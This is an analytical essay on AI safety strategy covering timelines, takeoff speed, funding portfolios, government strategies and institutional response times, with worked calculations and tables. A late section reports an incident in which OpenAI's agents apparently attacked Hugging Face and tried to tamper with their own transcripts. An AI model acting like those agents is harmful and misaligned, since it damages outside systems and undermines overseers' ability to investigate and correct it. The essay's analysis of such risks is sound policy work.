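Carlsmith reasons that a slowdown helps by giving safety researchers more time before the next, more dangerous generation of systems. But it also postpones the benefits of safe superintelligence, which might prevent deaths and other catastrophes. About 0.75% of the world's people die each year, and he puts the risk of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI at around 0.1% a year. Even if safe superintelligence would eliminate both, he calculates that another year of delay is worthwhile as long as it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere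 between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. The lower figure is for someone who cares mainly about the survival of civilisation, and the higher one is for someone who cares mainly about people alive today.

He thinks research could easily achieve this for several years, though perhaps not for decades. If everyone had left alignment research to campaign for a pause, research might not achieve it even in the first year. The pause could still save lives by postponing the danger, but it would do little to make the eventual systems safer. MIRI would answer that a Halt lasts until the field is ready. Carlsmith doubts that a ban could hold for decades, because many countries might eventually be able to break it, new governments can withdraw from agreements, and inspectors can't easily tell whether someone is working on better algorithms.

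So he imagines restraint more as a series of checkpoints than as one long stop. At each level of capability, developers would have to meet a safety standard before going further. Governments would need the power to hold them back until they did, and researchers would need to do the technical work of figuring out what the standard should be and how to meet it. He also expects that AI systems will be able to do much of the alignment research, whereas restraint depends on the decisions of people and institutions and is probably harder to automate.

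Carlsmith acknowledges that restraint could backfire. An international regime strong enough to stop everyone else would give a lot of power to whoever ran it. Democracies might slow down while authoritarian governments caught up, and a clumsy campaign could turn AI safety into a partisan cause without making anyone safer. He is more hopeful about domestic rules, since states already make airlines and nuclear power stations prove that they are safe. Such rules would be useful even without a treaty, although they would restrain only companies in one country.

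His position also rests on the weak premise that a community can do both kinds of work well, and he gives no figures for how much should go to each. If money and people are scarce enough, splitting them may leave both the Off Switch and the alignment method unfinished.

### The same preference from opposite forecasts

The worked example can reproduce both cases for institutional work with three imaginary funders. All three value institutional work at 4 and technical work at 1 in a slow takeoff, but they disagree about the rest.

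| Funder | Chance of fast takeoff | Technical work if fast | Institutional work if fast | Expected value: technical | Expected value: institutional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expects gradual change | 10% | 3 | 0 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Fears fast takeoff, doubts alignment | 90% | 0.5 | 1 | 0.55 | 1.3 |
| Fears fast takeoff, trusts alignment research | 90% | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 1.3 |

The first two funders both prefer institutional work, although one thinks fast takeoff is nine times as likely as the other does. The last two agree about takeoff speed but make opposite choices because they disagree about what technical research could achieve in a fast takeoff. So a funder who prefers institutional work doesn't necessarily expect a slow takeoff.

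People with very different expectations about AI could all support more governance, so it is more informative to ask which institutions they would build. A funder who expects gradual change might pay for better cyber defences in hospitals and clearer liability law. One who fears a fast takeoff and doubts that alignment will work would rather pay for chip monitoring and emergency powers to stop training runs. Narayanan and Kapoor would count most such powers as extraordinary, because these restrict people before any harm has occurred. Barnett and Scher, however, call continued light regulation "extremely unsafe".

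## The case for a portfolio spread across scenarios

A community could also divide its effort among several scenarios. Ord argues that nobody knows enough about when transformative AI will arrive to plan for a single date, so people should spread their work over all the plausible ones. His argument is about timelines, but an early takeoff is more likely to be fast, so a community that prepares for many dates also prepares for different takeoff speeds.

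### Broad timelines

Ord defines transformative AI as a system that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median arrival date is 2038, with an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years. He gave the same median in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), an interview recorded in July.

He has two reasons for such a wide range. First, well-informed people disagree, and anyone with a narrow forecast has to assume that equally well-informed people are almost certainly mistaken. Second, forecasters known for one date usually have wide distributions. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project is known for short timelines, and his single most likely year for AI that matches top experts at nearly everything is 2028. But he gives only a 27% chance that it will exist by then. His median is 2030, and he sees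 about a one in ten chance that it will take more than 25 years. His forecast puts 28% on the current American presidential term, 35% on the next, 13% on the one after that and 24% on later ones, so a planner who prepared only for the most likely term would have about a two in three chance of being wrong.

Disagreement justifies a wide range only if nobody can tell which experts to trust. Most forecasts have moved earlier in recent years, which is some reason to give late ones less weight. But the size of these shifts suggests that the forecasts were never based on much evidence. A large survey of AI researchers produced dates about 30% closer in 2023 than in 2022, and Kokotajlo's dates have since moved slightly later.

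Ord warns that officials could misuse this uncertainty. A minister might pick the most convenient plausible date for transformative AI, like a mayor who hears that a volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as usual because it probably won't. Or the minister might wait for experts to agree, but they may not agree until AI is already transforming the world.

### Hedging or betting

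In this debate, hedging means giving scenarios where transformative AI arrives early a larger share of the work than their probability alone would justify, because the world is least prepared for them. Suppose the chance of transformative AI within five years is 20%. A community that devoted 35% of its effort to that scenario would be hedging, while one that devoted 90% would be betting on it.

Ord thinks governments, academics and civil society hedge too little. He thinks the people already working on AI safety hedge strongly and may now be betting rather than hedging, but he isn't sure because nobody can see all their work.

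Whether work counts as a bet or a hedge also depends on the forecast. In February 2026, 59 people at a meeting of leaders in AI safety and existential risk answered a survey about AGI, which the organisers defined as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. Their median date for AGI was 2033. The definition differs from Ord's, and the guests mostly had similar views, so the figure is weak evidence of what experts in general expect. But if the respondents act on it, they may see work that Ord would consider a bet as a modest hedge.

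One reader of his essay thought the community was hedging badly. The reader argued that researchers who study problems other than alignment often assume long timelines and rarely ask how anyone would solve those problems if AI came soon. Both complaints can be right, because a community might put too much technical work into the next three years and still have almost no institutional plan for them. Greenblatt replied that most people should focus on short timelines. He accepts the wide distribution of timelines but thinks work aimed at the early part of it has more leverage.

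### A later world is a different world

If transformative AI arrives in 2028, the American president, the leading companies and the main methods will probably be the same as in 2026. Ord expects much more to have changed by 2035. China may have built its own advanced chip industry, partly in response to American export controls, or it may have invaded Taiwan and cut the West off from its largest source of chips. Today's leading AI companies may have gone bankrupt. Unemployment caused by AI may have made regulation popular, and he suggested in the interview that slowing AI down could even win votes.

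These differences matter most for institutional work. Someone preparing for 2028 has to persuade today's officials and executives, so they have good reason to design rules those people might accept. Someone preparing for 2035 can work on a treaty that no government would sign now, and gains little from tailoring it to people who will have left office by then. Ord adds that people who take late scenarios seriously should avoid claims that would discredit them if nothing dramatic happens for ten years. Covering several dates therefore requires different institutional projects, as well as more patience with the present ones.

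### A book that takes five years

Many useful projects take years to have an effect, such as founding a research field, rising through a government department or completing a doctorate. Ord estimates that it takes about five years to plan a book, sell it to a publisher, write it, publish it and wait for it to have an effect. He thinks transformative AI has about a one-in-five chance of arriving within that time. If the book is worthless when transformative AI arrives first and keeps its full value otherwise, the project keeps about 80% of its expected value.

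The calculation is correct, but it treats all worlds as equally important. If work in early worlds has three times the leverage, as in Levin's calculation, being late in those worlds loses more value. The loss is then 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 out of a total of 1.4, so the book keeps 0.8 / 1.4, or 57%, of its value. The table adds the case of someone who agrees with Greenblatt that the chance within five years is about 50%.

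| Chance that AI arrives first | Value kept with equal leverage | Value kept if early worlds have triple leverage |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 57% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% |

A five-year project therefore has to be between 1.25 and 4 times as good as one that pays off immediately to be worth choosing. Ord grants that immediate work gets an extra multiplier because AI safety is neglected now, which can matter more than the risk of being late. But he also thinks a person's best option is often several times better than their second best. He guesses that when the best option takes five to ten years, it remains the best about half the time after adjusting for timing. He told Wiblin that even a 50% loss matters little for a project with 10 or 100 times the impact.

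His examples are Giving What We Can and the field of AI governance. He co-founded Giving What We Can, a charity, in 2009, and it has since attracted more than 10,000 members. He first heard about AI governance from Allan Dafoe ten years ago, and the field now employs hundreds of people. Because he chose these examples knowing that they had succeeded, they show how much a slow project can achieve but not how many similar projects failed, which a planner also needs to know.

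### Preventing a takeover or improving what follows

Forethought asks which dates suit which kinds of work, and begins by separating two ways to affect the long-term future. *Takeover impact* is the good that people do by making an AI takeover less likely. *Trajectory impact* is the good they do by improving the future that follows if there is no takeover, for example by stopping a small group from using AI to seize power. Let P be the chance of avoiding a takeover and V the value of a future without one, on a scale from 0 for a future after a takeover to 1 for the best achievable future. Then:

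takeover impact = increase in P × V

trajectory impact = increase in V × P

If the chance of avoiding an AI takeover (P) is 60% and the value of the future without a takeover (V) is 0.2, raising P by 10 percentage points adds 0.02 to expected value, and raising V by 0.1 adds 0.06. Raising V is worth more when a takeover is less likely.

Forethought compares its 2027 and 2035 scenarios for the full automation of AI research with a third, set in 2045. In the 2027 scenario, one of today's leading American companies probably automates AI research first, takeoff is fast, and no binding international agreement exists. By 2035, the leader might be Chinese, and governments and businesses would have had a decade to get used to AI at least as capable as that of early 2026. By 2045, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead, and takeoff is probably slower still.

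Mia and Will, who wrote the note, each estimated V for each date by multiplying four probabilities. Each row in the table is conditional on no takeover and on the rows above it having gone well.

| | Mia, 2027 | Mia, 2035 | Mia, 2045 | Will, 2027 | Will, 2035 | Will, 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people do not end up controlling almost everything | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
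| No other catastrophe, such as a great war or pandemic | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Enough people with good values have power | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Society reflects well and rival groups can strike bargains | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| **Value of the future (V)** | **0.21** | **0.27** | **0.14** | **0.044** | **0.068** | **0.043** |

Mia's four figures for 2045 actually multiply to about 0.16, but the order of the dates stays the same.

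The first row shows why both authors prefer the middle date. In the 2027 scenario, Mia thinks the United States has an 85% chance of gaining a decisive advantage over every other country, and a 22% risk of a coup if it does, so the overall risk of this outcome is about 19%. By 2035 it falls to about 5 or 6%, because American dominance is less likely and a slower takeoff makes coups harder. But her chance of a decisive Chinese advantage rises from 10% to 30%, and she thinks about half of those cases would lead to extreme concentration of power, so the risk from that path rises from about 5% to 15%. The sum of the two risks is lowest in 2035. A reader with a different view of Chinese or American politics could easily rank the dates differently.

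### What the 29% and 54% mean

Forethought's 30–50% advantage for the 2035 scenario over the 2027 one comes from the last row of the table, where the ratio between the two dates is 0.27 / 0.21 = 1.29 for Mia and 0.068 / 0.044 ≈ 1.54 for Will. To be as valuable, work on the 2027 scenario therefore has to reduce takeover risk by at least 29% more than work on the 2035 scenario on Mia's figures, or 54% more on Will's. Will's values are about a quarter of Mia's or less, but this doesn't affect the choice, because only the ratio between the dates matters.

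These thresholds don't account for how likely each scenario is. They double if automation around 2035 is twice as likely as automation by the end of 2027, which is now little more than a year away. The person would then have to achieve a reduction about 2.6 times as large in the early scenario as in the later one on Mia's figures, and 3.1 times as large on Will's.

Most of the advantage of 2035 comes from the two rows that are hardest to estimate. If the figures for good values and good reflection were the same at both dates, the future would be worth only about 4% more in 2035 by Mia's estimates and 6% more by Will's. Mia calls these figures "illegible guesses", and if she had put both of hers for 2027 eight percentage points higher, 2027 would have come out slightly ahead. Forethought also warns that the authors might have reversed the ranking if they had made their estimates on a different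 day. They regard the method as more important than the numbers. The method does correct an oversight, since people who argue for early scenarios usually compare only how much risk they could remove.

Forethought favours early scenarios for direct workers and later ones for funders partly because the scenarios have different shortages. In the 2027 scenario, skilled people are scarce, and Forethought finds it hard to see how anyone could usefully spend tens of billions of dollars before the deadline. By 2035, new organisations will have had time to grow. If takeoff is slower, there may also be a period when funders can buy large amounts of research from AI systems that people still control.

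For trajectory impact, Forethought tentatively recommends focusing on still later scenarios, such as 2045. It expects the chance of avoiding a takeover to rise with time, because safety research will have grown and takeoff will probably be slower. It is less clear whether people could improve the future more by then, since they would understand the problems better but might have lost their influence. Many safety researchers now work at or with the leading companies, and they would have much less access to a government project, especially a Chinese one.

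The AI safety community can prepare for a range of dates when advanced AI might arrive. Researchers could test safeguards for today's models while other people help a promising candidate win state office. Forethought considers the political work more useful if advanced AI arrives in 2035 or 2045, when the candidate may hold higher office.

### Three strategies for governments

The best institutional work may also change with the scenario. A 2024 comparison considered three strategies that Western governments could follow:

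- **Cooperative Development:** governments regulate AI companies, cooperate internationally and help trustworthy developers to build defensive technology before dangerous systems spread.
- **Strategic Advantage:** the United States and its allies take control of AI development and race to build an aligned system first.
- **Global Moratorium:** countries jointly stop or slow development above a certain level of capability.

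The table shows roughly which strategy performed best. "Easy" means that methods close to current training methods are enough to align very capable systems, and "very hard" means that aligning them requires a fundamentally new approach or is impossible.

| Alignment | AI in under 5 years | AI in 5 to 20 years | AI in over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Strategic Advantage, or a moratorium if AI is almost here | Cooperative Development | Cooperative Development |
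| Moderate | Strategic Advantage or a moratorium | Cooperative Development with stronger institutions, or Strategic Advantage | Cooperative Development |
| Very hard | Moratorium | Moratorium | Cooperative Development |

The best strategy also depends on takeoff speed. Cooperative Development works best in a slow takeoff, because rules and defensive technology have time to spread and no country gets far ahead. Strategic Advantage suits a fast takeoff, because one central project can decide quickly and a small lead soon becomes a large one. A moratorium is most attractive if takeoff would be fast, but countries need time to agree on one, so they would have to prepare it in advance or react together as soon as the danger became obvious.

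The table assumes that governments know which cell they are in, that all three strategies are feasible, and that nobody prefers one of them for other reasons. A critic objected that uncertainty favours a moratorium much more than the table suggests, because losing control of AI is far worse than delaying it unnecessarily. If losing control is ten times as bad, and cooperation is certain to fail when alignment is very hard, then a moratorium that works is the better choice whenever the chance of very hard alignment is above about 9%. One of the people who made the table agreed that uncertainty strengthens the case for a moratorium, but replied that a half-successful one could be the worst outcome, because it might hold back the most careful developers while others carried on.

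A funder can pay for research on a race, a moratorium and Cooperative Development, but a government can't follow all three strategies at once. A race makes rivals less willing to discuss a moratorium, so if a foundation funded campaigns for both, they might largely cancel each other out. Governments could start with whichever strategy is easiest to leave. They can gradually tighten cooperative rules until they amount to a moratorium, or switch to a race if cooperation fails, but an arms race is very hard to stop once it has begun. This is a good argument for Cooperative Development as a default, as long as takeoff is slow enough for governments to notice that they need to change course.

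### Diversified communities, specialised people

A community can cover many scenarios without each member covering all of them. Wiblin reports that Ord's preferred solution is "specialisation across a portfolio". Someone should work on each plausible period, but people who can achieve something now should carry on, and those with a rare chance to build an institution over ten years shouldn't abandon it because AI might come first. On this view, it isn't a mistake for a researcher to work only on short timelines unless everyone else does too.

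Specialisation is more productive because people need time to become useful in a field. Suppose two people have ten years each, and two fields each take three years to learn. If both people split their time equally between the fields, each field gets four productive years, two from each person. If they take one field each, each field gets seven.

Communities run into diminishing returns long before most individuals do. *The Value of Diversifying*, an essay about the effective altruism movement, argues that a growing community should spread over more areas for this reason and to use a wider range of skills. It adds that exploring new areas may turn up something much better than the existing options, in which case the community might shift its attention there and end up covering no more areas than before.

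According to the reference entry *philanthropic diversification*, donors need to coordinate because, if they all give to the charity they think best, they can together give it more than it can use well. Suppose ten funders each notice that a new auditing programme could use $10 million, and each gives it $3 million. The programme gets three times what it can use, and a chip-monitoring project that was everyone's second choice gets nothing.

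Differences of opinion can spread effort across scenarios to some extent without a coordinator. In the February survey, people who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards putting more resources into preventing an AI takeover, and those who expected it later wanted to put in less. If everybody acts on their own forecast, the community covers both periods. But the coverage then depends on who belongs to the community, and one that recruits people with similar views will leave some scenarios with almost nobody working on them.

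### When spreading effort leaves everything too small

Diversifying can also fail because many projects achieve nothing below a certain size. An inspection team that can visit only one data centre in fifty won't reassure a rival country, and a coalition that is ten votes short can't pass its bill.

Suppose each project must spend $4 million a year before it achieves anything, and its results then grow with the square root of any further spending. A funder with $24 million a year can choose among six equally promising projects, each for a different scenario.

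| Projects funded | Spending on each | Spending beyond the fixed cost | Total results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $24m | $20m | 4.5 |
| 2 | $12m | $8m | 5.7 |
| 3 | $8m | $4m | 6.0 |
| 4 | $6m | $2m | 5.7 |
| 5 | $4.8m | $0.8m | 4.5 |
| 6 | $4m | $0 | 0 |

With a budget of $24 million and a fixed cost of $4 million per project, funding three projects is the best choice and covering every scenario is the worst. For a budget B, a fixed cost F per project and n projects, the total is √(nB − n²F), which is largest when n = B / 2F. At the same fixed cost, a funder with $48 million should support six projects, and a funder with $8 million should support only one. A community should therefore cover more scenarios as its budget grows.

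If the projects aren't equally promising, the best number to fund is often smaller. In the example, a third project is worth funding only if it would achieve at least 82% as much as each of the other two for the same spending. This funder would give nothing to an equally good project that prepares for a scenario half as likely. That does no harm if a second funder pays for the project in full, but it would be a mistake for both funders to give it a token grant.

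These figures are illustrative, and fixed costs vary widely. Three people can study the internals of a publicly available model, while a treaty needs lawyers, inspectors and diplomats in several countries. Minimum project sizes may therefore limit institutional work more often than technical work, although experiments on the most advanced models also need a lot of compute. People may be scarcer than money. Participants at the February meeting broadly agreed that AI safety is short of talent, and spreading three good managers across six projects creates the same problem as spreading too little money across them.

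A funder can sometimes avoid the choice by starting small and expanding later, but only if takeoff comes late enough. A project that begins at $1 million a year and grows by 25% annually passes the $4 million threshold after a little over six years. This is early enough for a takeoff in 2035 but far too late for one in 2028. Projects for late scenarios can therefore begin with a few people, while projects for early ones need to be close to full size from the start.

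## How likely it is that institutions have time to act

Most institutional work pays off only if takeoff lasts long enough and institutions then use the time. For a measure that takes a given number of months to adopt:

chance of adoption in time = (chance that takeoff lasts that long) × (chance that institutions act, given the time)

If takeoff has a 60% chance of lasting long enough for governments to respond, and they would use the time in half of those cases, the chance of a timely response is only 30%. Forecasters mostly argue about whether takeoff will last long enough. In 2026, a serious incident and several legal deadlines provided evidence about whether governments would use the time.

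### Forecasts of how long takeoff will last

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project published odds for the time between the Automated Coder and superintelligence. It ran its model many times with different parameter values. With the settings of Eli Lifland, one of its forecasters, takeoff lasted less than a year in 26% of the runs and less than three years in 43%. Lifland's own odds are higher, at 30% and 60%, partly because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. He therefore puts about 40% on a takeoff of more than three years.

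These odds are for a takeoff that ends at superintelligence, defined here as an AI whose lead over the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks is twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional. Takeoff would be shorter if it ended at the earlier milestone of an AI that matches top experts.

The spread is wide because small differences in the feedback loop have large effects. In the model's median case, if better research taste were the only source of progress, each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the last. In 38% of runs the doublings get shorter, and in 17% each takes less than about 70% as long as the one before. Growing compute and better coding also speed up progress, so takeoff can be fast even when better taste alone wouldn't sustain it.

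The forecasters took only some of the model's parameter values from data and guessed the rest. Kokotajlo trusts the model less on takeoff speed than on timelines. He also expected little new evidence about speed during 2026, because people disagree more about how to model takeoff than about the value of any parameter. A 2026 revision added the time developers need to train a new AI model with each improved method, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. The revised forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so they leave out any time governments might gain by slowing it down.

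A change in when advanced AI is expected to arrive is only weak evidence about how fast takeoff will be. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. That leaves over a year less to prepare, but it affects the expected length of takeoff only through the weak link between early and fast takeoffs. Arrival forecasts can also depend heavily on a single parameter. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, uses 8 parameters where the AI Futures Project used 33. It warns that changing one of those 33 could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

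Some of the year's most alarming statements were also about how soon dangerous AI might arrive. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that AI systems would soon be able to improve themselves without human help and that he feared no one was prepared, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026). Christiano, who has long expected a gradual takeoff, now sees "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", as Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports. He could believe this and still expect a gradual takeoff, since gradual progress can reach a dangerous level soon.

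At least one survey question mixes the speed of takeoff with its timing. In August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance that growth in *effective compute*, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, people with a strong forecasting record, gave 8%. Someone who expects a three-month takeoff in 2032 would have given as low a probability as someone who expects no acceleration at all.

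### How strong the feedback loop is

Two papers from September 2026 use the economics of research to study takeoff speed. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) ask whether automated AI research could compress years of advances into months or less. Their co-authors include Pachocki, Anthropic's Jack Clark, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

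How long institutions have to act depends heavily on *r*, the return to research effort. Better AI adds research labour, but ideas become harder to find. Once AI does all the research, progress accelerates if *r* is above 1, continues at a steady rate if *r* is 1, and slows if *r* is below 1. The main study that Chan and colleagues rely on used historical data from three subfields of AI and found central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, the pace would increase tenfold within about 1.5 years of full automation, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

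The simple feedback law behind such estimates also determines when the acceleration would become visible. In that law, which *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) builds on, fully automated research labour grows in proportion to software quality. If r is constant and the pace is ten times the original after 18 months, the formula gives:

pace after t months = original pace × 1 / (1 − t/20)

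The pace takes ten months to double, but it reaches five times the original by month 16 and ten times by month 18. Those 18 months contain about 46 months' worth of progress at the original pace, and 32 months' worth of that comes in the last eight months.

The formula gives an infinite pace at 20 months, which Chan and colleagues treat as the point where the model breaks down, not as a prediction. Such curves have misled people before. In 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a similar curve to two thousand years of world population data. It reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, but population growth slowed long before then.

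Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether the loop is already strong enough. Their test is for *self-sustaining acceleration*, which means that progress would keep speeding up even without more people or chips. They multiply three numbers:

- the return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort;
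- the proportional increase in research effort from more capable AI;
- the increase in capability from more efficient algorithms.

Acceleration sustains itself if the product of the three numbers is more than 1. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. They take the first number as 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both seem to have tripled each year, and estimate the third at 6.5. The second must then be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each additional point on the index has to make AI research about 15% more productive.

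Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% per index point. The index rose by 16 points from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside its coding agent, to Claude Opus 4.8. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, estimates of how much AI sped up engineering work varied but were not clearly above zero. More recently, engineers at Anthropic reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Over 16 points, a factor of four is about 9% per point, whereas 15% per point would need a factor of more than nine. Cunningham and colleagues think even the factor of four is very likely an overestimate. In a METR survey, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, which would be only 2–4% per point.

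But an average over 16 points can hide a recent change. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and again over the last four, each of the last four added about 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues say the gain per point has been rising, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon.

The threshold also depends on the return to research, which corresponds to r in the other paper. If r is 1.2 instead of 1, the threshold falls from 15% to about 13%. If r is 1.9, it falls to about 8%, which the estimated 9% already exceeds. Better data on r could therefore change whether the estimate passes the threshold, even if the models stay the same. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally grew 100-fold in six months. If research effort is growing that much faster and algorithms aren't improving faster to match,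 r is below 1, which would push the threshold above 15%.

The two papers conflict less than their headlines suggest. Chan and colleagues agree that automation had not yet reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion, although they think the newest systems are probably getting close. Their tenfold increase is what might happen after full automation, whereas the 15% test applies to AI research as companies do it now. Passing the test would mean progress had begun to accelerate by itself, but takeoff could still last years if the product were only slightly above 1.

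### Limits on the fastest takeoffs

Even with plenty of automated researchers, some steps take time. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) focuses on *generation time*, the time it takes to go around the feedback loop once. He shows that growth can run away to infinity only if this time rapidly approaches zero. Training runs for new models can currently last three months or more. If every generation needed a three-month run, a three-month takeoff would have room for one new generation and an 18-month takeoff would have room for six.

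Developers can avoid some of the delay from long training runs by repeatedly improving the same model after its main run, and more efficient training would shorten the run. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either method can go. Long training runs are therefore a good reason to doubt a takeoff of a few weeks, but a weaker reason to doubt one of 18 months.

Compute and data could also slow progress. The evidence on compute is mixed, because nobody knows whether useful experiments must grow along with the largest models. If small experiments remain informative, millions of automated researchers could share existing chips. Internet text is on track to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028, but models can practise on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check.

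Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect narrow capabilities to accelerate before broad ones. AI might solve old mathematical puzzles and write excellent software while improving slowly at work that is hard to check. Governments would then get a warning before AI surpassed experts at everything. That warning would not help much against cyberattacks, which depend on the skills that would improve first.

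### What the companies' own figures show

The most direct evidence comes from AI companies, which decide what to publish. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude "led" less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August, where "led" means that AI did the work with only high-level human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, according to its September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development.

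A 26% share of the work doesn't mean that research is 26% faster. Suppose research steps happen one after another, and AI does 26% of the work instantly while people do the rest at their old speed. Research would then be only about 1.35 times as fast. To double the speed, AI would have to do half the work instantly.

This may be why the steep rise in automation has not yet brought an equally steep rise in progress. Anthropic announced that it may soon meet its definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", which implies that it had not yet done so. Pistillo and colleagues also cite a METR report that AI is probably helping Anthropic improve its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. That is a large change, but well-specified tasks are where early acceleration is most likely.

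Automating the last human steps could speed up progress far more than automating the first ones. Anthropic reports that Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for a person. A session that never had to wait would finish five times as fast. As a company automates more steps, the remaining human steps make up a larger share of the total delay, so the company is more tempted to automate those too. Progress could therefore look fairly normal for most of the automation process and then speed up when people are no longer involved.

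This evidence doesn't support a confident forecast. The measured feedback is below the threshold on the central estimate, but it is rising, and the threshold is uncertain by almost a factor of two. A reader could reasonably put the chance of a takeoff shorter than a year anywhere from 10% to 60%.

### How long responses took in 2026

The attack on Hugging Face gives some idea of how quickly organisations react to an undisputed AI incident. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them. The agents had tried to tamper with their transcripts, which could have made a slower or less capable investigation much harder.

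On 26 August, OpenAI, METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research published reports on the attack on Hugging Face (Fortune, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the breach in the second week of September (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*). The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection and competition agency, was also investigating the leading AI companies. That investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack (Axios, 2026, *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety*), so it isn't evidence of how fast the agency reacts.

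Laws take much longer. New York's RAISE Act, which regulates developers of frontier models, takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, 2026). In the European Union, an amending law has moved the AI Act's duties for "high-risk" systems to 2 December 2027 for one group and 2 August 2028 for another (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

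The table compares these delays with takeoffs of three lengths. Delays for the incident are counted from the end of the attack, and delays for the laws from 1 November 2026, when a hypothetical takeoff begins. The last three columns give the share of each takeoff that would be over when each step happened.

| Step | Delay | 3-month takeoff | 18-month takeoff | 60-month takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
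| Hugging Face discloses the attack | 3 days | 3% | 1% | under 1% |
| OpenAI identifies its agents | 7 days | 8% | 1% | under 1% |
| OpenAI, METR and Redwood publish reports | 44 days | 48% | 8% | 2% |
| Senate inquiry opens | about 8 weeks | 62% | 10% | 3% |
| New York's act takes effect | 2 months | 67% | 11% | 3% |
| First delayed EU duties apply | 13 months | too late | 72% | 22% |
| Second delayed EU duties apply | 21 months | too late | too late | 35% |

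In a three-month takeoff, companies could still react to an incident, but the public would learn what happened only about halfway through. A senator would open an inquiry with five weeks left, and somebody would still have to draft, pass and enforce a rule. An 18-month takeoff leaves time to investigate and for some laws that legislators have already passed to take effect. A five-year takeoff leaves time for all of these steps and probably for one or two corrections.

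The table understates how long institutions would take to act on a new problem, because it starts counting after legislators had already written these laws. The laws also cover only part of the danger. Chan and colleagues say that current reporting rules either don't adequately cover the use of AI for research inside companies or don't specify what companies must report. The EU's high-risk duties mainly concern uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, so applying them on time would not have slowed a takeoff inside a laboratory.

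Governments also may not notice a takeoff when it starts. Hugging Face could report an attack on its own systems, but faster research inside a company has no outside victim to report it. Pistillo and colleagues describe companies' disclosures as voluntary and sporadic, with each company choosing its own measures. Suppose a government notices only when the pace of progress has doubled, which takes ten months in the earlier formula. If it then needs a year to pass and implement a law, the law arrives after 22 months, when the 18-month acceleration is already over. If the law already exists and officials need three months to activate it, it takes effect after 13 months, when the pace is just under three times its original level.

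A company may also need a long time to comply. Gan considers an 18-month takeoff in which the monthly risk of catastrophe must stay below a fixed ceiling. Without further protection, the final model would carry about 57 times the permitted risk. Safety research would have to halve the risk almost six times, and each halving would take 2.9 months even if the laboratory devoted all its compute to it. Compliance would therefore take at least 17 months, nearly the whole takeoff. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, so this estimate could be badly wrong, but a ceiling that comes into force halfway through takeoff may be impossible to meet without a long halt.

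### Whether more time leads to more action

Ord and Carlsmith expect a slower takeoff to strengthen political will, but it could also weaken it. If AI becomes more capable every year without a catastrophe, the warnings will look more and more like false alarms. Meanwhile, hospitals, banks and ministries will come to depend on AI, so stopping it will be more disruptive.

Gradual progress may also lack an obvious moment to stop. Before the first nuclear test, physicists calculated whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Scientists also examined fears about the particle collider at CERN before switching it on. In both cases, people could point to a single event that might cause disaster. In a slow takeoff, each new model is only a little more capable than the last, so a company can argue every time that a small step doesn't justify a halt. The two cases are limited evidence, since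 the experts in both concluded that the danger was negligible, and nobody knows whether they would have stopped otherwise.

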